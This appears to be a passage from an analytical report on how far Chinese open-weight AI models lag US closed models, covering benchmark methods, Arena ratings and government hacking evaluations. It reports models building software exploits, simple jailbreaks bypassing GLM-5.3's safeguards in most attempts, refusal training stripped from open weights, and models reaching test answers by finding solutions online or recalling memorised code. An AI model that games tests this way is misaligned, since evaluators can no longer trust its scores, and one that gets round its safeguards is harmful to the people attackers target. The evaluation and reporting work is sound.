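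Z.ai had made a stronger claim for GLM-5.2, placing its coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI measured 75 per cent for GLM-5.2 and 87 for Opus 4.8. The gap was larger on PortBench, where GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 61. Even the older Opus 4.6 had scored 60 on PortBench in May. GPT-5.5 reached 78 per cent, and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected users, reached 80.

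The change from eight months to six is weak evidence that China was catching up, because GLM-5.2's scores were very close to DeepSeek V4 Pro's. GLM-5.2 was 7 points ahead on the cyber test, where DeepSeek's score was partly an estimate. On the seven other benchmarks that CAISI reported for both models, GLM-5.2 was ahead by an average of 0.6 points, and on PortBench it was 2 points behind.

The two evaluations also used different tests. In July, CAISI reported no results for abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek had trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points in May. It added ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build working attacks from known software flaws. The overall fit used 15 benchmarks instead of 16. So some of the two-month improvement may come from the change of tests. Refitting both models on a single set of benchmarks would show how much.

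CAISI has published no newer estimate of the general lag. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking ability. CAISI's 17 September assessment of GLM-5.3, which Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) discuss in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, also covers only hacking ability.

### Longer lags on private benchmarks

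Like CAISI, an independent analysis from 2026 found a longer lag on tests that developers cannot see. It compared open-weight and closed models on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. The best open-weight models were roughly four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Including only Chinese open-weight models gave almost the same results from July 2024 onwards.

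The analysts divided each benchmark into score thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart. For each threshold, they measured how long after the first closed model the first open-weight model crossed it. For example, the gap was 4.3 months wherever o1-preview was the first closed model to cross a threshold and DeepSeek R1 was the first open-weight model. They collected about 110 gaps and dated each by the release of the open-weight model.

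This method tends to give longer lags than a count based only on the highest score reached. Suppose four closed models reached 35, 40, 45 and 50 per cent on a test ten, eight, six and four months ago respectively, and the open-weight record was 30 per cent until today. A new open-weight model that scores 50 per cent closes all four gaps at once, and the average lag is seven months. Counting only from the day a closed model reached 50 per cent gives four months. The figure of eight to ten months therefore cannot be compared directly with Epoch AI's four. The comparison between public and private tests is fairer, because the analysts used the same method for both.

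The lag measured on private tests may still overstate the real one. People who run private tests often test open-weight models through outside hosting companies that promise not to keep the questions, and faults in a host's setup can lower a model's score. Closed developers also had more exposure to some of the "private" questions than open-weight developers did. OpenAI had access to questions from FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, and the makers of ARC-AGI ran closed models through the companies' APIs. If this exposure helped the closed models, it made the gap look longer.

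When an important model had no result on a benchmark, the analysts had to judge whether that model would have crossed a threshold first. They left most of these judgements to Claude Opus 4.7 but overruled some of them, in each case accepting a gap that Claude had rejected.

On both public and private benchmarks, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and then grew. The two groups have no benchmarks in common, so a flaw in one test is unlikely to explain the trend in both.

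### Why scores might fall on secret questions

The simplest explanation is leaked questions. People post benchmark questions and answers online, and developers who collect training data from the web can pick them up, deliberately or by accident. A model trained on them can then reproduce an answer without being able to work it out.

Answers can also leak during a test if the model has internet access. CAISI checked transcripts from Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking tasks, and found three instances in which GPT-5 had solved a task by finding the solution online, and one in which OpenAI's o3 had. It found none for the DeepSeek and Alibaba models it examined, so the leaks it found helped only US models.

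A developer can also tune a model to a public test without using its questions. It can train on similar problems, try many versions of the model and release the one with the best scores. The scores then rise faster than the model's performance on other work. Epoch AI considered this a plausible explanation for open-weight models' weaker results on private benchmarks.

The remaining possibility is narrower training. Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can grade, and these tasks are also convenient for training. A developer with less varied data may therefore produce a model that is good at these tasks and weaker at others, even without aiming at any particular test. The large developers of closed models probably have more varied data and more feedback from business customers. Distillation could have a similar effect if the outputs taken from the stronger model cover only some kinds of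 task.

Secrecy alone does not explain CAISI's results. DeepSeek V4 Pro's largest deficit, 39 points, is on CTF-Archive, which is public. PortBench also differs from SWE-bench Verified in the task as well as in secrecy, since it involves rewriting a whole program rather than fixing one bug. In the July results, Opus 4.8 beats GPT-5.5 by 6 points on SWE-bench Verified but loses to it by 17 on PortBench. That difference alone is not enough to conclude that Anthropic trained on leaked questions.

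GPT-5.4 mini scores within 3 points of DeepSeek V4 Pro on both software tests, both science tests and the cyber test. DeepSeek drops from 74 per cent on the public SWE-bench Verified to 44 on the secret PortBench, and GPT-5.4 mini drops by a similar amount, from 73 to 41. If DeepSeek's public score were inflated, GPT-5.4 mini should have done better than DeepSeek on PortBench, unless OpenAI had inflated its own model's public score in the same way.

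A comparison with Opus 4.6 suggests the opposite. DeepSeek does about as well as Opus 4.6 on the science tests and slightly better on the mathematics tests, but Opus 4.6 leads by 16 points on PortBench and 17 on ARC-AGI-2. The science and mathematics tests may be too easy or too narrow to show what the larger US models do better.

These comparisons suggest that a large part of DeepSeek's deficit comes from weaker performance on long or unfamiliar tasks, whether or not the questions are secret, but they don't rule out leaks or tuning. The analysis of 17 benchmarks is better evidence that secrecy matters, because it covers more tests. However, its public and private groups also differ in content. For example, all three of its reasoning benchmarks are private. To isolate the effect of secrecy, testers would have to write new questions that match a public benchmark in type and difficulty, then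 compare each model's scores on the two sets.

### Objections to the government's figures

Outsiders cannot check whether PortBench's tasks are fair, whether its hidden test cases contain errors or whether CAISI ran them correctly. Publishing the tasks would make checking possible but would also let developers train on them. In May, CAISI promised a detailed description of the test, which would help outsiders judge its fairness but would not let them reproduce the scores. Researchers can examine the same skill with *RepoMod-Bench*, which covers 21 real programs in eight languages.

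But secrecy explains less of CAISI's estimate than this objection suggests. PortBench has only half the weight of one domain. The cyber test is public, and the ARC Prize Foundation controls the questions in ARC-AGI-2, so another organisation could check those results.

Secret test questions may also be more exposed to US developers than to Chinese ones. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers, so the Chinese developers never received the questions. It reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud APIs, so the questions passed through systems operated by US companies or their cloud partners. This would give US developers an advantage only if they kept the questions and trained on them, and there is no evidence that they did.

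CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers, which does address another complaint, that a faulty host might have weakened them. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA-Diamond before relying on its own. For GLM-5.2, it used a compressed version of the weights that Z.ai appears to serve to customers, and reproduced Z.ai's results on two tests.

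CAISI's position in the US government is a more general reason for suspicion. The Decoder wrote in *China is falling behind in the AI race* that the centre probably has a political agenda. When NIST announced an earlier evaluation in September 2025, in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. There have since been further reasons to doubt the centre's independence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that Lutnick invited two White House officials around April 2026 to help manage the centre, and that the administration planned in October to move three of the centre's senior staff to the White House.

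A published method limits what a biased tester could do unnoticed, though it cannot remove a conflict of interest. Anyone can rerun the public tests, which make up seven of the nine in the May evaluation. CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese models. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to use than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and it put GLM-5.2 only six months behind. The UK's AI Security Institute, or UK AISI, reached a similar result to CAISI's on hacking ability. It found GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, while CAISI's comparison implies about four.

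The Decoder also objected that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap, while the Artificial Analysis index shows one that has stayed roughly constant. The two charts use different tests and scales, and a widening score gap does not necessarily mean a longer lag. In its text, CAISI claims only that the US tends to lead by about eight months.

The choice of domains is harder to defend as neutral. CAISI says it fixed its benchmarks in advance, which would prevent it from dropping tests on which DeepSeek V4 Pro did well. But its September 2025 evaluation had already found that DeepSeek's models trailed most in software engineering and cyber security. Someone choosing tests for the next evaluation could have predicted which ones would produce a large gap, even before V4 Pro was tested.

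There is also no neutral way to weight the domains. A government worried about cyber attacks has good reason to give hacking a fifth of the weight, but a company that wants help with scientific questions does not. Giving less weight to the domains with the largest score gaps would not always shorten the estimated lag. CAISI matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability with Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and its overall ability with GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Its lag in hacking was shorter than its overall lag, even though it scored far below the leading US models on both hacking tests. A large score gap can represent only a few months when the leading models in a domain are improving quickly.

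CAISI's testing conditions may also suit some models better than others. For tasks that require an agent, CAISI put every model in the same scaffold, the software that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. It also gave every model the same budget, which was one million weighted tokens on PortBench and CTF-Archive. A token is a word or part of a word. Output tokens count in full, while input tokens count at 25 per cent when the model first reads them and at 2 per cent each time the scaffold sends them again.

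An invented example shows how an agent uses up this budget. Suppose it writes 300,000 tokens, reads 400,000 tokens of new material and receives 20 million tokens of input in total, because the scaffold keeps resending the conversation. The weighted total is

300,000 + 0.23 × 400,000 + 0.02 × 20,000,000 = 792,000.

An otherwise identical agent that wrote twice as much would reach 1,092,000 and use up its budget before it finished. Giving every model the same budget therefore favours concise models. That may suit someone who cares about cost, but someone who wants to know the most a model can do would prefer a larger budget, especially for a cheap model such as DeepSeek's.

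CAISI acknowledges that these conditions affect the scores. It says its results on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in instructions, scaffolding and budgets. In July, CAISI found that scores on the mathematics tests were 5 to 10 per cent lower without a prompt from Z.ai that told the model how to lay out its answer. That drop is larger than the difference between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on any of the three tests.

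For the July capability tests, CAISI also switched off the US models' system-level safeguards, which can block some requests, so that refusals would not lower the models' scores. This suits comparing what the models can do, but ordinary customers use GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 with those safeguards on and may get worse results on hacking tasks.

CAISI uses the same scaffold and budget for every model, so none gets more time or better tools than another. This does not show whether DeepSeek would gain more than GPT-5.5 from a larger budget or a scaffold designed for it. CAISI could test this by repeating PortBench with several budgets and scaffolds, and could publish the scores for each.

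## How far behind on hacking tasks

CAISI's comparisons put GLM-5.2 about four months behind the US frontier in hacking and six months behind overall, and the lag varies across kinds of hacking tasks. Government institutes, companies and independent researchers tested the same few models in 2026, so these differences are easier to see in hacking than in most domains. Most of them compared open-weight models with closed ones. The leading open-weight models were Chinese and the leading closed ones came from US companies, so the open-weight lag in these tests is also China's lag.

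### Short tasks and long exercises

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AISI in July 2026, compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with older closed models on two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. The 18 easiest need a technical background but little security experience, and the eight hardest need an expert with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at every task.

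The other kind was the cyber range, a simulated computer network that the model has to attack from start to finish without help. AISI's main example, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI ran each model ten times and recorded how many steps it completed.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model at the same level | Lag |
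|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Long exercise | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Long exercise | None (below Claude Sonnet 4.5) | At least 7 months |

AISI's summary figure of four to seven months covers both of GLM-5.2's lags, but it understates DeepSeek V4 Pro's. On the long exercise, DeepSeek's model lagged by at least seven months, because it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed model of its time. The five-month estimate for short tasks may also be too low, since Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, placed DeepSeek's score between those of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which is more than three months older than Opus 4.5.

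These lags are counted from the release of the matched model. Epoch AI's method counts from the next clear advance instead. For GLM-5.2 on the short tasks, that advance was Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, so the lag would drop from four months to about two.

In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag was six to ten months. It seems to have shrunk since then, but two models are little evidence of a trend, and outsiders cannot check the earlier results. AISI says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it did no special tuning to improve their performance.

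### Why a longer task might mean a longer lag

Mistakes add up over a long task, which can widen the gap in scores between models but does not by itself explain a longer lag. Suppose a long exercise consists of ten short tasks in a row, and a model has to succeed at all of them. An old closed model and a new open-weight model each succeed at 90 per cent of the short tasks, and the newest closed model at 97 per cent. The first two would finish the exercise 35 per cent of the time, and the newest closed model 74 per cent of the time. The score gap grows from 7 points to 39, but the open-weight model still matches the same old model, so the lag stays the same.

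The lag can grow on the long exercise only if the exercise depends on something the short tasks don't test, or if the results are misleading because there were so few runs. AISI says a model may get stuck partway because it lacks the hacking skill for a particular step, or because it can't keep planning and acting over such a long attack. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which fits either explanation. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because the number of completed steps doesn't show which explanation is right, and because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. It does report broadly similar results on its other ranges.

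The security company Irregular found a similar lag on its own long scenarios. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, its report, says that every publicly evaluated model scored zero on them at the end of 2025. Closed models solved the first few in early 2026, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached the same threshold that summer. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, traces the closed models' progress back to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Kimi K3 came out seven months later, in July 2026.

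Researchers can also compare models by the length of the tasks they can complete. A study described in 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452* estimated how long hacking tasks take human experts, and ten security professionals helped calibrate the times for 291 of the tasks. The best models succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert 3.2 hours. GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, was 5.7 months behind the closed frontier. That is between GLM-5.2's two lags, but the figure combines short and long tasks, so it cannot show whether the lag grows with task length.

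### Kimi K3 in the joint UK–US tests

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together and published their results on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's release and before Moonshot had published the weights. The table's 76 per cent average for the top US models comes from Shen (2026), *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

| Result | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
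|---|---|---|---|
| Score on ExploitBench | 76% | 32% | 24% |
| Average steps completed in The Last Ones (of 32) | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress towards an exploit, a working attack on a software flaw. In its most severe outcome, the attacker can run any code on the target. The leading US models achieved this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 achieved it for none.

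The institutes did not convert these gaps into months, but one milestone allows a rough estimate. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, as AISI reported in April, and Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts in July, a lag of about three months. But the best closed models completed it in six or seven of ten attempts, and by that standard Kimi K3 had not caught up. Ten attempts are also too few to measure reliability well, since one success is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

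The size of the gap also depends on which US models are compared. In CAISI's own July report, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38 per cent on ExploitBench and GPT-5.5 scored 41 per cent, both much closer to Kimi K3's score than the 76 per cent in the joint assessment. The two sets of scores are only roughly comparable, because GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent in one and 24 per cent in the other.

The institutes called their assessment preliminary. They could run only some tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, and ExploitBench alone determined its overall hacking score. They also switched off the US models' system-level safeguards. The Last Ones is easier than a real target because it has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately built-in route to the goal.

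The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that the results support US accusations that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's models. Distillation could leave a model further behind in hacking than overall if the closed models refused most hacking requests, since the model would then learn little about hacking from their outputs. But this gap has many possible causes, and CAISI found the opposite pattern in GLM-5.2, which was closer to the frontier in hacking than overall.

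### GLM-5.3 and the jumps of April 2026

In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 matched models from February, before those jumps. AISI therefore warned that this result does not predict whether later open-weight models will match the April models.

The jumps were large compared with earlier progress. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploit building, into a single index. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. If open-weight models had followed that trend four months behind, they would have matched Mythos Preview 11 months after its release, in March 2027.

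On one test, an open-weight model announced only four months after Anthropic's Mythos Preview did about as well. Z.ai announced the model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August 2026, and Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic compared the two. GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco 2026, *GLM-5.3*), a difference small enough that chance could easily produce it. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and might gain from restrictions on open-weight models, but has no obvious reason to exaggerate how well a rival's model compares with its own.

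In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai attributes all the gains over GLM-5.2 to post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on large amounts of text. The company writes that hacking ability developed faster than it expected and that scores on exploitation benchmarks more than doubled. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that exploit-building ability had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

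Other tests put GLM-5.3 further back. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch AI published on 16 October, reports that GLM-5.3 scores on Epoch AI's cyber index where the closed frontier stood six to seven months earlier. Counting back from GLM-5.3's announcement gives January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview, while counting back from the publication date gives March or April, which would agree better with Anthropic's result.

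On the index, open-weight models look further behind in hacking than they do in general, where Epoch AI's latest average gap is four months. But that average uses a lenient matching rule and covers an earlier period, either of which may explain the difference.

According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), GLM-5.3 also trailed the leading closed models on Irregular's long scenarios. It completed three of the 13 at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

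Z.ai's own figures show that the gap between its model and US models depends on the skill being tested. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent for finding flaws, compared with 83.8 for its US competition, but 54.4 per cent for exploiting them, compared with 78.0.

Models may score well at finding flaws partly because they have memorised the code. When Irregular planted flaws in open-source code, GLM-5.3 could sometimes recall the original and compare it with the altered version. Pogorelec reports that recalled code played a part in about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined. Closed models also do this, so it is unclear whether memorisation makes the lag look shorter or longer.

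The best closed models have since improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route. The two OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI tested no open-weight models in that study, so it can't show how far behind they are.

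### The lag as preparation time

During the lag, people who defend computer systems can use the best closed models, if they have access, to find and fix flaws before attackers can get similar capabilities without the same safeguards. The developer of a closed model can monitor its use, block requests and ban customers. Once the weights are public, the developer permanently loses these options, and users can often remove the model's training to refuse harmful requests. Z.ai acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people modify or use GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

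Anthropic used this reasoning when it limited the release of Mythos Preview to trusted defenders through Project Glasswing. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. By late September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that comparably capable models had arrived. They also reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts in their simulated tests.

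Defenders' preparation time can differ from the published lag. Preparation time starts when defenders get access to the closed model, which may be before or after its public release, and ends when the open-weight model's weights are published. Z.ai, for example, planned to publish GLM-5.3's weights two weeks after announcing the model. Defenders also need a forecast of the lag, but AISI's figures only measure past lags.

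A flaw that has been fixed can still be dangerous until users receive the update. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. The model produced working exploits for six recent releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

People disagree about whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach of its own systems after guardrails on US models blocked its requests. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics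 in a week, faster than a hospital can.

So far there is little public evidence of serious harm. According to Blanco, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open-weight models, observed on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 in the month or more since its weights were released. But victims may not know which model an attacker used, and a month is a short time to judge by.

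### Equal ability at a lower price

The open-weight models in AISI's study were also much cheaper than the closed models they matched. On short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. A full run of the long exercise cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI based these figures on the developers' advertised prices. It compared the open-weight models with older closed ones, so a newer closed model of equal ability might have narrowed the difference.

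AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, but an attacker or a defender is more likely to have a fixed amount of money. One long run with Opus 4.6 costs as much as about 71 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A model that succeeds at a task one time in 20 has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 71 independent attempts. On a task like that, the lag would be shorter at equal cost than at equal tokens. Repeated attempts would not help if the task includes a step the model can never complete.

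The lower price also helps defenders, particularly those who maintain widely used software on small budgets. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it offered to have a GLM model scan open-source projects for bugs if the maintainers wanted it.

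## Claims that China has caught up: Stanford's 2.7 per cent and Kimi K3

Several widely reported figures from 2026 suggest that Chinese AI is almost level with American AI. In April, Stanford University's annual AI report put the gap at 2.7 per cent, and Bloomberg Intelligence later gave a figure of 6 per cent for June. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, some headlines declared that the US lead was over. These claims are based on score gaps and rankings, and some imply a lag of several months when the gap is converted into time.

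### How Stanford calculated 2.7 per cent

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the US–China performance gap as "effectively closed". Its evidence is a single leaderboard run by Arena, a website where people ask two AI models a question and vote for the better answer. In March 2026 the top US model, Claude Opus 4.6, was rated 1,503, and the top Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, was rated 1,464.

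The difference is 39 points, which is 2.7 per cent of the lower rating and 2.6 per cent of the higher one. The report gives no formula for the percentage, and its figures aren't consistent. It gives the 49-point gap between the best closed and open-weight models as 3.3 per cent in its highlights, which matches dividing by the higher rating, and as 3.4 per cent in its main text, which matches dividing by the lower one.

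Press coverage added to the confusion. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reported that the gap had largely closed. The Next Web (2026) wrote that it had collapsed to 2.7 per cent, from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The older figures are differences in test scores, such as 60 per cent against 80, and the newer one is a ratio of two ratings, so subtracting one from the other does not show how much the gap narrowed.

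### What a difference in ratings means

Arena's ratings resemble the Elo ratings of chess players. If one model's rating is D points higher than another's, the expected share of votes it wins against that model is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

If two models' ratings differ by 40 points, voters would prefer the higher-rated one in 55.7 per cent of comparisons, leaving out ties.

The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so Arena could add 1,000 points to every rating without changing any prediction. The percentage gap would change, though, as it does in each row of this table.

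| Change to every rating | US model | Chinese model | Difference | Gap in per cent | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,503 | 1,464 | 39 | 2.7 | 55.6% |
| Add 1,000 | 2,503 | 2,464 | 39 | 1.6 | 55.6% |
| Subtract 1,000 | 503 | 464 | 39 | 8.4 | 55.6% |
| Subtract 1,400 | 103 | 64 | 39 | 60.9 | 55.6% |

Ratings are around 1,500 only by convention, so a gap of 2.7 per cent is no more informative than one of 61 per cent. Percentages of these ratings also make large differences in quality look small. In May 2023, GPT-4 led the best open-weight model, Vicuna-13B, by 174 points, which Stanford HAI gives as 15.2 per cent. By the rating formula, voters would have preferred GPT-4 73 per cent of the time.

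The win rate does have a fixed meaning, but its size depends on what people ask. Suppose two models answer nine questions in ten equally well, so voters choose between them at random, and one model always wins on the tenth. That model would win 55 per cent of the votes and lead by 35 points. If half the questions were hard enough to separate the models, it would win 75 per cent and lead by 191 points. Many everyday questions are easy for any leading model, so a model with a small lead on Arena could still be much better at difficult work.

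CAISI's scale uses the same 400-point rule, but its points measure the odds of solving a task, so the two kinds of rating can't be compared directly.

Developers may also adapt to the leaderboard. Stanford HAI cites a 2025 analysis by Singh and colleagues, which argues that rankings become less accurate if companies can test model variants privately. For example, if a company tested ten equally good variants whose ratings had random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, and kept the highest-rated one, its rating would be about 15 points too high on average. That is more than a third of the 39-point gap between the US and Chinese leaders. The error would shrink if Arena then rated the chosen variant again from scratch. Companies in both countries could do this, which makes the gap less certain but doesn't show whether it is too large or too small.

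Stanford HAI's figures can also be roughly converted into months. The top US rating rose 98 points in 13 months, from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, the 39-point gap that Stanford expresses as 2.7 per cent represents about five months of progress. The estimate assumes steady improvement and a stable scale, and neither assumption is quite right, but five months is well within the range of lags that Epoch AI and CAISI found.

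The gap had also grown over that period. In February 2025, DeepSeek-R1 trailed the top US model by only 5 points, which Stanford HAI gives as 0.4 per cent. The large reduction came between 2023 and early 2025.

### Bloomberg Intelligence's 6 per cent

Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, put the gap between US and Chinese models on top AI benchmarks at 9 per cent in May 2026 and 6 per cent in June, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. The average over the previous 12 months had been 10 to 15 per cent. The article mentions LiveBench, a public ranking of language models by test scores, but does not explain how the analysts calculated the percentages.

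Test scores have a natural zero, so a percentage difference between them means more than one between Arena ratings, but it is still ambiguous. If the best US model scores 80 and the best Chinese model scores 75, the gap is 5 percentage points, 6 per cent of the US score or 7 per cent of the Chinese score. A small percentage difference in scores can also mean a large difference in failure rates. A Chinese model scoring 89.3 would be 6 per cent below a US model scoring 95, but would fail more than twice as often.

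The drop from 9 per cent to 6 coincided with one release, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which came out on 16 June and topped an agentic coding ranking. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored about the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro on most of its own tests, so the improvement may be specific to the tests Bloomberg Intelligence used. The analysts called the narrowing a trend and pointed to Kimi as evidence that Z.ai's success was not a one-off. Kimi K3 came out in July, too late to affect the June figure.

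### The launch of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model so far. It was also the first Chinese model to lead Arena's ranking for front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* gives its rating as 1,679, ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 1,631 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,618. The 48-point lead over Fable 5 puts China 2.9 per cent ahead by Stanford's method, and implies that voters prefer Kimi K3's work to Fable 5's 57 per cent of the time.

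Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Kimi K3 third on the Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several benchmarks. Kimi K3 scored 57 points, behind Fable 5 with 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 59, and ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 with 56.

Moonshot also published its own table of 35 benchmarks. A few of the results show how uneven the comparison was:

| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 4.8 |
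|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE Marathon (long coding tasks) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 40.0 |
| FrontierSWE (difficult software engineering) | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 | 66.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (work on a command line) | 88.3 | 84.6 | 88.8 | 84.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 | 91.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 | 49.8 |

scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, counted the wins across the whole table. Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. About half of the 12 wins over Fable 5 were by a point or less.

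Moonshot chose the benchmarks, and 24 of the 35 test either computer vision or agentic work. The table contains no tests of hacking, biology or long documents, and scaling01 found no serious test of mathematics in it. Moonshot ran Kimi K3 in its own scaffold on many of the coding tests, while several of the rival scores came from public leaderboards and other companies' announcements. The scaffold made little difference on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark for which Moonshot reported that Kimi K3 scored 67.5 in Moonshot's scaffold and 67.3 in the leaderboard's.

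Moonshot AI claimed less for its model than much of the coverage did. *Kimi K3* (2026) acknowledges that the model trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, and that users will notice the difference.

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) opened by declaring that the commanding US lead was gone. Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, reported Moonshot's claim that Kimi K3 was competitive with Fable 5. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* cited a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI" by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The Nasdaq Composite share index fell 1.4 per cent the day after Kimi K3's launch, and MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* described the release as adding to a sell-off already under way.

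Some of these articles described a short lag below their headlines. Axios wrote that Kimi K3 had caught up with models that defined the US frontier "just weeks ago", and analysts quoted in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) also described the lag in weeks. That was accurate on the Intelligence Index. Opus 4.8, the model just below Kimi K3, came out 49 days before Kimi K3, and Fable 5, the model just above it, came out 37 days before. scaling01 used these dates to calculate a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months. With a three-point tolerance, the lag would be zero, because Kimi K3 was three points behind the leader.

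Axios suggested that an eight-month US lead might have collapsed to weeks. The eight months came from CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the weeks from Arena and similar rankings. Most of the apparent collapse came from switching tests. Lags calculated from the Intelligence Index were already short earlier in 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* matches DeepSeek V4 Pro with Claude Sonnet 4.6, for a lag of 2.2 months at release, and GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4, for a lag of 3.4 months. CAISI put the same two models eight and six months behind.

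### First in web design and seven months behind in mathematics

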